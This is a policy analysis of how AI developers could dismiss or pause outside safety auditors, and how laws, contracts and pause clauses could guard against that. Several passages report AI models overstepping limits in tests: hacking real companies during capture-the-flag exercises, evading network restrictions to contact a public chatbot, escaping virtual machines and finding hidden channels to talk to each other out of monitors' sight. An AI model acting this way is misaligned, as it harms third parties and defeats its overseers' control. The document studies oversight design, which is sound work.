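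Innocent stops slow the process by giving cover to boards that are hiding a bad finding. If security emergencies and other good reasons stopped 30% of the 80 sound audits instead of 5%, only 43% of stopped audits would hide a bad finding. If the rate stayed at 5% but only 2% of all audits were heading for a bad finding, the share would be about 27%. Disclosure also becomes a weaker deterrent as it succeeds. If it worked so well that boards stopped only 20% of the audits heading for a bad finding, half of all stops would be innocent, and a board with something to hide could stop its audit more safely than before.

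A disclosure rule fails when readers' suspicion harms the company much less than proof of a violation would. For example, a signed finding that Larkfield broke its own framework could help the Illinois attorney general win a lawsuit, but suspicion could not. The rule also fails if the notice appears after the model is on sale, or if the company avoids the rule by withdrawing the auditor's access or letting the contract lapse. A sensible rule would therefore cover every engagement that ends without a report and every long interruption, whatever the company calls it.

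The notice would be a stronger deterrent if a regulator acted on it. The PCAOB, which inspects American audit firms, chooses which audits to examine based on risk rather than at random, according to National Law Review's *Notes from an evening with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*. An AI regulator could likewise treat a stopped audit as a reason to inspect the developer. Larkfield's board would then gain less by stopping its auditor, since an inspector might find the failed test anyway.

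### How the law protects financial auditors

Company boards had reasons to get rid of awkward accountants long before anyone audited AI, and lawmakers have responded with several kinds of protection.

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act takes the decision to dismiss an auditor away from management. With few exceptions, a company listed on an American stock exchange must have an audit committee of independent directors, who may not accept consulting or advisory fees from the company. The committee is directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, and for settling disagreements between the auditor and management. An exchange may not list a company that breaks these rules. A chief executive who wants to dismiss the auditor therefore has to persuade the committee to do it.

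The White House accord adopts part of this design, but it does not give its board committee control over hiring or dismissal. The Illinois Act does not mention a committee. It requires the company to retain an auditor, so a chief executive could hire one and dismiss her a few months later. AEF-1's ban on developer control of the evaluator might cover a threat of dismissal, but it does not specify who within the developer may end the work.

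Section 303 of Sarbanes-Oxley bars directors, officers and people acting under their direction from fraudulently influencing, coercing, manipulating or misleading a current auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. When the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote detailed rules under this section in 2003, its examples of improper influence included threatening to cancel an audit engagement because the auditor objected to the company's accounting, so a threat can break the law even if the company never carries it out.

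Illinois has a partial equivalent in its ban on false or misleading statements, which is not limited to public statements. Larkfield could be in breach if a manager lied to the auditor about the failed test, but the ban would not protect her if he told her the truth and threatened to dismiss her for reporting it.

American law also requires a listed company to disclose its auditor's dismissal or resignation publicly, on Form 8-K, within four business days. The company must state who ended the relationship, whether the board or audit committee approved the change, and whether there were serious disagreements, including over the scope of the audit, in the previous two financial years or since. It must also ask the departing auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with this account, and file that letter. The company does not have to give its reason for the change, so if there was no reportable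 disagreement, the notice can look similar whether the company wanted a lower fee or the auditor had found a problem.

These notices can severely harm a company. In October 2024 Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI, disclosed that its auditor, Ernst & Young, had resigned because it was no longer willing to rely on management's representations. The company's shares fell by about a third that day. A special committee later reported finding no evidence of misconduct by management. Investors clearly read such a notice much as they should if the invented figures were right, but they may also punish a company that did nothing wrong.

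Illinois does not require a notice when a developer dismisses its safety auditor. The nearest rule requires a developer to state, when it releases a new model, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Under that rule, Larkfield could write that an outside firm "carried out limited work". A publicly listed developer must report within four business days that it has dismissed its accountants, but Form 8-K has no corresponding item for safety auditors, although a general item on the end of major contracts might occasionally apply. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

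The United Kingdom goes further by giving the board no power to dismiss an auditor. Under sections 510 and 511 of the Companies Act 2006, only the shareholders can remove an auditor before her term ends, by a majority vote at a meeting. Whoever proposes the removal must give the company at least 28 days' notice. The auditor can write a statement in her defence and have the company send it to every shareholder. If it arrives too late to send, she can have it read aloud at the meeting.

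Section 519 also requires the departing auditor of a listed company, a bank or an insurer always to explain why she is leaving, and other auditors often have to do the same. The company must then circulate the explanation or ask a court to suppress it, for instance on the ground that the auditor is using it to publicise something defamatory. This corrects a weakness in the American notice, because readers get the auditor's reasons in her own words. The shareholders' vote is less useful, because Larkfield's investors may want the release even more than its directors do, and a founder with most of the votes could remove the auditor alone.

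Some evaluators of AI companies hold only a small part of this right. Apollo Research may tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm information, and METR may publicly question Anthropic's redactions. Both rights apply to a report the evaluator is still free to publish. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms on reports, redactions and attestations, but none of the quoted terms covers what Apollo could publish if OpenAI ended the engagement early.

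In the European Union, Article 38 of the 2006 directive on statutory audits allows a company to dismiss an auditor only on "proper grounds", which exclude differences of opinion about accounting treatments or audit procedures. If an auditor leaves in mid-term, both the company and the auditor must inform the regulator and explain why. The rule is easy to evade, because a board that dislikes the auditor's opinion can usually cite some other fault, such as lateness, but the board must still be able to defend that reason to the regulator. The rule does not help an auditor whose contract expires.

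The AI Evaluator Forum's non-binding letter asked for something very close to Article 38, because its condition on retaliation protects an evaluator's choice of "reasonable evaluation methods" as well as her conclusions. The Illinois Act does not list proper or improper grounds for dismissal. AEF-1 offers little protection against non-renewal, because it leaves developers in control of future access, as Bak-Coleman argues. An AEF-1 checklist also accompanies a reported evaluation, so if Larkfield dismisses the evaluator before she reports, there may be no document to attach the checklist to.

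All of these financial rules depend on the company being unable to avoid the audit. The largest American companies must file audited accounts within 60 days of the end of the financial year. A company that dismisses its auditor in January still needs an auditor's signature weeks later, and the new firm has to ask the old one about disagreements with management, so dismissal tends to delay the company. But no American law makes an AI developer wait for an audit before releasing a model, so Larkfield can dismiss its auditor and release its model sooner. Copying the notice and the departing statement into AI law would help, but they would be much stronger if the developer also had to produce a finished audit by a fixed date.

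### Who inside the company could refuse

If a rule bars management from dismissing the auditor, it must give that power to someone else. Developers have created, or could create, several bodies that might hold it.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, and their main power is to choose and remove directors. Yoshino and Lemos report that directors appointed by the trust now hold a majority on the board. If the board dismissed METR over a damaging finding, the trustees could replace the directors they had appointed, though they would have to admit that they had chosen badly. The risk of being replaced might discourage directors from dismissing METR, but replacing them would not bring METR back in time for a release.

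When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could override the trust by changing its powers without the trustees' consent. Yoshino and Lemos object that the trust's governing agreement is not public, so outsiders can't judge how easily shareholders could use this power. They also object to the trustees' one-year terms, under which a trustee who blocks a popular decision may be out of office within a year.

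OpenAI's safety and security committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that has controlled the company since a restructuring in 2025. Its chair, Zico Kolter, joined the foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company board's meetings as an observer. The committee is therefore a little further from management than an ordinary board committee. Unlike an audit committee, it can also ask the company to delay a release. If management dismissed an assessor, the committee could insist that the company not release the model until another assessor had finished the work.

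This power matters because a board can also keep its auditor and ignore the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. But the foundation's board appoints the committee and could change its members, and at the time of the restructuring most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. A committee that answers to largely the same people as management is a weak defence against a decision they all support.

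Internal auditors are better placed to notice a quiet override. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team under a chief audit executive who reports directly to the board. The team could be entirely in-house or hire outside specialists where it lacks expertise. It would examine the company's models, the technical systems around them, and its governance, including release decisions and the controls on who can override them. Such a team could look up who closed the outside auditor's account, when, and on whose orders, and tell the directors before the release.

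Gomez and colleagues compare how much friction each kind of audit causes. Model audits cause the most because they can directly delay a release, while governance audits cause little because they mostly examine procedures and decisions. Larkfield's managers could plausibly claim that an outsider's tests were slowing an urgent launch, but they would struggle to say the same about an internal check of the access logs.

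Internal audit protects an outside auditor from managers, but not from the board. The board approves the internal audit plan and can drop an item from it. Under professional standards, the board also decides whether to appoint or remove the chief audit executive. If the board wants to stop the outside audit, the internal audit team has nobody higher in the company to report this to.

Meta's Oversight Board has the best financial protection of the four. Meta launched it in 2019 to decide disputes over which posts the company should remove from Facebook and Instagram. Meta put $130 million into a separate trust to pay for it, added $150 million in 2022, and cannot take the money back. Yoshino and Lemos, both members of the board, recommend a similar design for AI companies, with irrevocable funding and fixed, staggered terms for members. The company could remove members only for cause.

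The Oversight Board has reportedly issued more than 200 decisions that bind Meta and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly three quarters of the recommendations at least in part. This is decent evidence that a large company can tolerate a critic it cannot dismiss. But a binding decision usually concerns a single post, and restoring a post barely affects Meta's business. A frontier developer might put up much more resistance to a finding that could delay its main product. Meta also keeps control of matters outside the board's remit. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting the board first. Meta could also decline to put more money into the board's trust.

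| Body | What it could do about a stopped audit | Who could override it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Replace directors | A large majority of shareholders |
| OpenAI's safety and security committee | Ask for the release to wait | The foundation's board |
| Internal audit | Find out who stopped the audit and tell the directors | The company's board |
| A body like Meta's Oversight Board | Publish a reasoned decision and keep working | The company, by narrowing its remit or not renewing its funds |

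AI auditors could adopt Meta's funding arrangement without the rest of its design. Larkfield could pay three years of audit fees into a trust when it signed the contract, and the auditor would receive them even if the board dismissed her. Koivula and Tlaie propose a larger version, a pooled AI Assessment Fund that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, could start. No single developer could then cut off an assessor's income. But a company could still deny a prepaid auditor the access she needs to do the audit.

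A trust or committee is better used to hold the power to dismiss the auditor. A developer could give a few independent directors sole authority to end an audit and require them to publish their reasons. Shareholders or the full board could still replace those directors, but they would have to do so openly and would probably need more time than a release schedule allows.

### A board vote three weeks before a release

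Larkfield plans to release a new model on 22 June 2028. On 1 June the auditor tells the board that the model failed its bioweapon test, that managers left the result out of their release memo, and that she expects to report a material deviation from the safety framework. That afternoon the directors vote five to two to dismiss her, citing "concerns about methodology" in the minutes.

The vote itself is probably legal in Illinois. The Act's audit section has no rule on suspending, dismissing or replacing an auditor. Larkfield will never receive the auditor's report, so the deadline for publishing it never starts. The company still needs a replacement, because skipping the audit is a violation. But it can argue that an audit in the autumn will satisfy its annual duty, and spend the summer looking for a more lenient firm.

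The release can go ahead, but it could create legal problems for Larkfield. Larkfield must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with the model, and that summary may be materially misleading if it leaves out the failed test. Releasing the model may also break the promise in Larkfield's framework, which would be a violation even without an audit.

The attorney general can act on these violations only after learning of them. The dismissed auditor knows about them, but the Act doesn't require her to report them and lets Larkfield impose confidentiality requirements. The Act exempts auditors' notes that reach the state from freedom-of-information requests, but it creates no procedure for handing them over. The replacement auditor might find the test in the autumn, but by then customers would have been using the model for months.

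Under European rules, the effect of the dismissal depends on which job the auditor was doing. Suppose Larkfield has signed the EU's Code of Practice. If she was only checking whether Larkfield followed its own framework, the Code never required her, and dismissing her doesn't affect Larkfield's obligations under it. If she was also the independent evaluator of the new model, Larkfield now needs another evaluator or an exception. The failed test makes it hard to claim that the model is as safe as an earlier one. It is also hard to claim that no evaluator was available, since Larkfield has just dismissed one and has only 15 business days left, too few for the 20-day public call that the Code suggests.

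A developer whose board suspended or dismissed its auditor would have to postpone the launch or offer the AI Office a weak excuse. Gomez and colleagues explain that the Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking that their risk management works, and to report the results to the board. Reporting to the board achieves nothing when the board itself stopped the check.

The AI Office could open its own evaluation, with experts whom Larkfield's directors cannot dismiss. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a draft of the detailed rules would give the Commission access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. Officials with that much access could find the failed test. If Larkfield refused them access, the maximum fine would be 3% of its revenue, or $300 million on revenue of $10 billion,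 compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. But the AI Office is unlikely to finish an investigation within three weeks.

A private contract could give the auditor the least protection or the most, depending on its terms. A company's lawyers would typically want a clause that lets it end the engagement at short notice, pay for the work done so far and keep everything confidential. Under that clause, the auditor would leave on 1 June with her fee and would not be allowed to explain why. Even if the board had breached the contract, a court would be more likely to award her money than to order Larkfield to let her back into the building. A non-profit that charged no fee might not recover much money either.

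A better contract would require the directors to give 28 days' notice, the British minimum for proposing an auditor's removal, and to keep her access open until the notice expired. Notice given on 1 June would expire on 29 June, a week after the planned release. The board would have to delay the launch or release the model while the auditor was still reading the company's files, and would gain little from the vote either way. The contract could also let her publish a short statement when she left, covering what she had examined, whether she had disagreed with the company, and whether she accepted its stated reason for dismissing her. This would let her warn readers without revealing anything about biological weapons.

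Larkfield could still try to avoid the notice period by announcing a security problem on 2 June and suspending her accounts indefinitely. The contract would also have to limit how long a suspension can last and specify who decides when it ends.

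## Pausing an audit and resuming it

If Larkfield suspends its auditor's accounts on 2 June, she keeps her title and contract, and the company can still tell customers it has an auditor. A pause therefore attracts less attention than a dismissal, even if it lasts until the model is on sale.

### Good and bad reasons to pause

An audit may be paused because the testing itself is dangerous. For example, an auditor who asks a model to break into an imaginary company may find that it has broken into a real one, and the test has to stop. An audit may also be paused when the testing is safe but a security or legal problem arises, such as a stolen laptop or a court order that freezes some of the company's files. If the company pauses the audit because it dislikes the direction of the audit, the pause is an override.

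A company that wants to stall its auditor can usually cite a real security problem, because a large developer probably has at least one unresolved in any given week. The company also holds the records that would show how serious the problem is. Motives can also change during a pause. Larkfield might lock the auditor out on Monday because of a genuine theft, fix the problem by Wednesday, and then see an advantage in keeping her out until the launch.

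Outsiders can still look at how much work the company stopped. If a test is too dangerous for the auditor to run, Larkfield's own engineers should normally stop running it too. If a model attacks real websites, Larkfield has a reason to stop running it, but not to keep the auditor from reading last year's test logs or interviewing staff. A company that halts all of the auditor's work while its own testing and launch continue as planned deserves suspicion.

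Outside evaluators can continue their work even during a serious security incident. METR and Redwood Research began their attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring on 21 July 2026, the day the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and finished on 11 August. They worked under tight restrictions; according to CNA, OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises.

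### Anthropic's pause in outside cybersecurity testing

Anthropic paused some of its outside testing that summer because the tests had become dangerous. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began searching old transcripts, and by the next day it had found three break-ins. Each happened while a model was trying to win a "capture the flag" exercise, which involves breaking into a fictional company's computer to find hidden text.

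In one incident, a model stole credentials from a real company and reached several hundred rows of its data. In another, a model published a malicious program in a public software library, where it was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic told the affected organisations and its testing partner, Irregular, on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July. Anthropic was right to stop the tests without waiting for anyone's permission.

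The restart is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced on 31 August that external cybersecurity evaluations had resumed, without giving the exact day, so the pause lasted at most 39 days. The company had set several conditions for organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards:

- By default, tests run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection is to the model. Testers check this before every evaluation.
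- Before a run, the model itself looks for ways out of the sandbox while people watch closely. Testers also confirm that the task has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task often looks for other ways to complete it.
- Every prompt states which targets and actions the exercise permits. It gives limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts that may turn out to be false.
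- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alerts a person if the model goes out of bounds, and ends the exercise.

Some tests need internet access. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model it had deliberately given this access had taken unauthorised actions online. For such tests, Anthropic and the evaluator will work out whether they can reliably detect and stop this behaviour.

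Accounts differ slightly on how binding the conditions are. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that Anthropic "requires" them, but Anthropic wrote that it had asked every such organisation to commit to them. The difference may not matter much in practice, since Anthropic decides who gets its unreleased models.

Anthropic identified the cause, wrote the conditions for the restart and decided that it had met them, with limited outside input. Irregular helped review the transcripts, and Anthropic plans to refine the conditions in consultation with its partners. But the announcement mentions no outsider who had to approve the restart, and METR's independent review of the incidents was still only planned.

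The pause was probably genuine. Anthropic also stopped its own cybersecurity tests, published embarrassing details, and set conditions that addressed what had gone wrong, and it had no audit to avoid. However, it paused internal tests only "briefly", so for part of the time it could apparently measure its unreleased models' hacking abilities when outside testers could not. A less honest company could take the same steps and let outside testers back in only when the results no longer mattered.

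An earlier pause at Anthropic shows why it matters who certifies a fix. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after repairs. It also found that its own reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. These reviewers may have been acting in good faith, but an employee who knows that colleagues are waiting to restart has more reason than an outsider to see a warning as a false alarm.

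### The halt at the US government's testing centre

Governments can also pause outside scrutiny. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests AI models before release and used to publish its assessments. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing while the administration implemented an executive order that President Trump signed the week before. This account comes from unnamed sources cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally.

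The motive for the halt is as hard to establish as it would be at Larkfield. Detailed findings about a model's hacking skills could help attackers, so the concern may have been security. But some officials thought the halt showed that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. The White House had also told CAISI to remove its May announcement of new agreements with three developers, and it is hard to see how that announcement endangered anyone. This was not a case of a company silencing its examiner, since OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had been urging officials to preserve the centre's power.

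The halt also had no clear end point, because outsiders can't easily tell when officials have finished implementing an order. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House completed its testing framework in August but did not publish it. Completing the framework seems to be a large part of implementing the order. The administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

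Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In early November, about five months after the June instruction, the centre was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then the administration had renamed it CAISSI, it had no permanent leader, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. If the instruction had expired after 30 days unless somebody renewed it in writing, officials would have had to give Congress a reason by July.

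### How other fields restart work

The US Government Accountability Office's Yellow Book sets standards for audits of government bodies and many organisations that receive federal money. If auditors end an audit before completing it and issue no report, the standards direct them to document the results of their work up to that date and why they ended it. Auditors use their professional judgment to decide whether and how to tell the audited body and other officials, and the standards do not require a public notice.

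Another Yellow Book rule is more useful for pauses. In a performance audit, which examines how well a programme works, auditors must report significant limits on their work, including denied or excessively delayed access to records or people. Under that rule, even if Larkfield restored the auditor's accounts a week before the deadline, she would have to tell readers about the delay if it had significantly limited her work.

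The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more detailed rules for restarting work. It can delay or suspend a human drug trial by ordering a clinical hold on grounds listed in federal regulations, such as an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, the agency first tries to resolve the problem with the trial's sponsor, usually a drug company. The order identifies the studies it covers and briefly explains the reasons for the hold. The agency must then explain the hold in writing as soon as possible, and within 30 days.

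To restart a trial, the sponsor must ask in writing and respond completely to every problem listed in the hold order. The FDA then has 30 calendar days to lift the hold or keep it, with reasons. Even if the agency misses this deadline, the trial can't resume until the agency gives notice that it may. The FDA can also impose a partial hold, for example by stopping a high dose while patients continue on a lower one.

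Nuclear regulation is stricter about who decides when to resume. Under US federal rules, if a reactor exceeds a safety limit on an important measurement such as pressure, the operator must shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, review the cause, and record how it will prevent a repeat. The operator may not restart the reactor until the Commission authorises it.

The Commission has also controlled restarts after serious problems elsewhere. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, down to a thin inner lining. The owner agreed not to restart without the Commission's approval. A special panel held public meetings as it worked through a checklist of repairs and management changes. The Commission allowed the restart in March 2004 and ordered yearly independent assessments for the next five years.

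An AI audit can't copy these rules unchanged, because in medicine and nuclear power the delay hurts the company. A drug company on hold loses money every week, so it has a strong reason to fix the problem, and the FDA can safely keep the trial stopped until it is satisfied. Larkfield loses little while its audit is paused, and may gain a lot. An audit should therefore resume on a fixed date unless somebody independent extends the pause. The FDA and the Commission don't let the company that would profit from a restart decide when it happens, and an audit contract should also keep that decision away from the company.

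### What the published AI rules contain

None of the following laws, codes and agreements has a published procedure for pausing and resuming a whole audit. The table lists the closest provision in each.

| Document | Rule on pausing the audit | Nearest protection |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | None | The auditor's right to all reasonably necessary materials |
| EU Code of Practice | None | A duty to use independent evaluators, with two exceptions |
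| White House accord | None | A board committee that receives the auditor's reports |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | None | Employee-level access and no retaliation |
| Anthropic's conditions for cybersecurity testers | None | A monitor that ends a single dangerous run |
| Anthropic and METR, incident investigation | None in the published terms | An extension, if both sides agree |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | None in the published terms | Apollo may list questions it could not assess |
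| White House testing framework | Unknown, because it is unpublished | Unknown |

In Illinois, a company could even argue that the law permits a pause. The Illinois Act does not exhaustively list the "security protocols" that developers may impose on auditors, so Larkfield's lawyers could describe a three-week lockout as one of them. The auditor would reply that locking her accounts denies her the access the Act guarantees. She would probably have the better argument, but Larkfield might launch before the attorney general acted.

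The audit section of the Act also does not require anyone to preserve test logs during an audit. The Act mentions "generally accepted auditing standards" but does not specify whether these include the Yellow Book. If they do, an Illinois auditor would have to document why an audit ended early.

The EU's rules for large online platforms offer a better model. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to help its auditors work in a timely manner and forbids it to hamper, unduly influence or undermine the audit. If the auditors can't examine something, their report must explain why. An unjustified pause would probably violate the ban on hampering. These rules don't cover an AI developer's safety audit, but a legislature could copy them almost word for word.

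OpenAI has asked for a delay at a later stage. Its principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit. But a company can take months over a repair, so the contract should set a publication date and let the auditor say on that date whether the flaw remains.

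Developers and auditors could include a pause rule in voluntary agreements without waiting for a law. A standard clause would spare small evaluators from negotiating one alone.

### A pause clause

A workable clause would have nine parts:

1. Permitted grounds. The company may pause work because of a specific danger from a test, a security breach or a legal order. Disputes about methods, cost or likely findings don't count. The pause covers only the affected work.
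2. Who may order it. One named security or legal officer, who has no responsibility for the release, may order a pause for the company. The auditor may order one too.
3. Written notice. Within 24 hours, whoever ordered the pause tells the other side, the board and any regulator what has stopped, why, and what has to change before it resumes.
4. Time limit. A pause lasts at most five working days. Only an independent person, whom both sides named in the contract, can extend it.
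5. Preservation of evidence. The company keeps all relevant logs, messages and model versions as they were when the pause began.
6. Continued contact. The auditor may still speak to the board and the regulator.
7. A stopped clock. The end date moves back by the length of the pause, plus any time the auditor needs to catch up.
8. Resumption by default. If the limit passes without an extension, the auditor gets her access back.
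9. Disclosure. The final report gives the dates of every pause, the stated reason, who ordered it and what work it prevented.

The time limit should allow extensions because some repairs take longer than a week. Anthropic spent up to 39 days on its new controls, and a rigid five-day limit might have forced dangerous tests to restart. But the company should have to convince someone else that it needs each extra week. All pauses on similar grounds should count towards the same limit. Otherwise Larkfield could reopen the accounts for one afternoon, announce a new problem and get another five days.

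A dangerous test should not restart merely because a date has passed, so the clause can limit automatic resumption to reading records and interviewing staff. A dangerous test would resume only when the independent person agreed that the company had met the conditions in its notice. If this never happened, the auditor would report the test as not done, so readers would know that the question was still open.

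The independent person could be the expert who settles disputes over redactions, since that expert would already have permission to see Larkfield's secrets. This person might be wrong about a security risk, and a mistake would mostly hurt the company. Larkfield could reasonably ask for a second expert to review urgent decisions, if the review took days rather than weeks.

Preserving evidence matters because a developer's systems keep changing while the auditor is away. METR and Redwood faced this problem even without a pause, because OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system during their three weeks there. They assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July. If Larkfield retrained its model during a pause and kept no copy, the auditor would return to a different model and might never be able to reproduce the failed test. Developers already save copies of their models during training,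 so keeping a few more should not be a great burden.

Giving the auditor the full reason for a pause can be a problem when the police are investigating a theft and want secrecy. The company could then tell the board, the regulator and the independent person immediately, and give the auditor the full reason later. She would still know that her work had stopped and when the time limit on the pause expired.

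### What a three-week pause costs

Suppose Larkfield hires an auditor for eight weeks, from Monday 1 May to Friday 23 June 2028, and plans to release its model on 26 June. She will spend three weeks reading records, three weeks running her own tests and two weeks writing her report. On 22 May, just before she starts testing, Larkfield reports a security problem and closes her accounts. It reopens them on 12 June.

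Unless the end date moves, the auditor has lost three of her eight weeks. Losing these weeks harms the audit more than losing any others would, because she had set them aside for testing. In the two weeks she has left, she can write a report based on Larkfield's own records, or rush through a few tests and write the report over a weekend. If she needs another week to find out what changed during her absence, she will have lost half the engagement.

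The same pause would do very different damage to some real engagements of 2026 and early 2027:

| Engagement | Planned length | Share lost to a three-week pause |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | About 3 weeks | All of it |
| Transluce's first assessment of OpenAI | 6 weeks | 50% |
| METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents | 8 weeks | 37.5% |
| Transluce's planned second assessment | About 8 weeks | About 37.5% |
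| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months | About 17% |

Short engagements therefore need the stopped clock most. Without one, METR would need Anthropic's consent to recover the time it lost to a pause.

With the clause in place, Larkfield's pause would have run out on 29 May unless the independent person extended it. If the security problem was real and the extensions were justified, the auditor would still have come back on 12 June. Her end date would have moved to 14 July, giving her the full three weeks for testing and letting her complete her report. But the clause would not have delayed the model's release, so Larkfield would still have released it on 26 June, before she had finished testing.

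## Whether auditors should be able to stop or restart AI development

Suppose no pause delays Larkfield's auditor, and she reports the failed bioweapon test three weeks before the release. What happens next depends on the effect the law or her contract gives her finding.

| Effect of a finding | Who decides whether the model goes ahead | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The company | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
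| Duty to respond in public | The company, which must give reasons | EU audits of large online platforms |
| Notice to a regulator | The regulator | Alerts from the EU's scientific panel on AI |
| Veto | The auditor | EU certification of riskier medical devices |

If an auditor's report is only advice, the developer's directors can read it and still launch on schedule. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a large online platform has one month after a critical audit to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify rejecting them, and it must later publish this response. A similar duty would make an AI developer explain why it was selling a model that had failed a test. But the developer can give poor reasons, and it might give them after the launch.

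A notice reports the finding to someone who can act on it. Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a model that seems to pose a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then investigate and, if necessary, have the company restrict or withdraw the model. These powers apply to models on the market, so they would not stop a training run. In Illinois, the attorney general's main option would be to seek a fine.

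Private bodies already hold something like a veto over riskier medical devices in the EU. A manufacturer can't sell one there until a "notified body", often one of the TÜV companies, has certified it.

A veto can also apply only to restarting work. A company may stop voluntarily after an accident, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, and the dispute is then over who decides whether it is safe to resume.

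### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause had two causes, the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

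Staff then considered each piece of work separately. Some resumed under new controls, and some had to wait for stronger isolation. Safety and alignment research moved to the secured environments first. Before going ahead with the largest run, OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the largest run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experiments, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

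The second pause followed a search exercise on 20 September, in which a model in training was supposed to find obscure information without internet access. When ordinary searches failed, the model probed the network restrictions, reached a public chatbot, tested it with a question about France and sent it 18 more requests for help. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic stop did not work and that staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after an alert. In August, OpenAI had written that staff should pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If this alert was top-priority, staff took five times as long as that.

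OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before restarting, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to attack the system again in search of others. Teams of its own AI agents did much of the attacking. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. They did find ways out of the virtual machines meant to confine them, and hidden channels for communicating with each other. OpenAI strengthened its defences and resumed on 1 October.

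OpenAI described all these decisions as its own. Its August post mentioned outside organisations only as something for the future, and its October statement did not mention any outside reviewer approving the restart. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that a federal review of frontier models existed in August but was voluntary. METR and Redwood Research had tested OpenAI's monitoring that summer, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) treats their findings as separate from the restart. The four embedded assessors signed their agreements more than six weeks after training resumed.

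OpenAI set the conditions for ending its September pause and decided for itself that it had met them. The pause was probably sincere, and eleven days is a long time in this industry, but OpenAI had already misjudged one restart that summer. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, reports that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. An outside auditor might also have missed the danger, but would not have been under pressure to keep the research on schedule.

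### Safety cases and vetoes inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes a full safety case for the company's largest training runs as an aspiration, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about whether the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use similar documents.

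Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review each case, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, and the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment, inside or outside the company.

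OpenAI's safety case for the run in the September incident assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did raise an alert, but the automatic stop then failed. An outside auditor could have tested both assumptions and the automatic stop before the run began.

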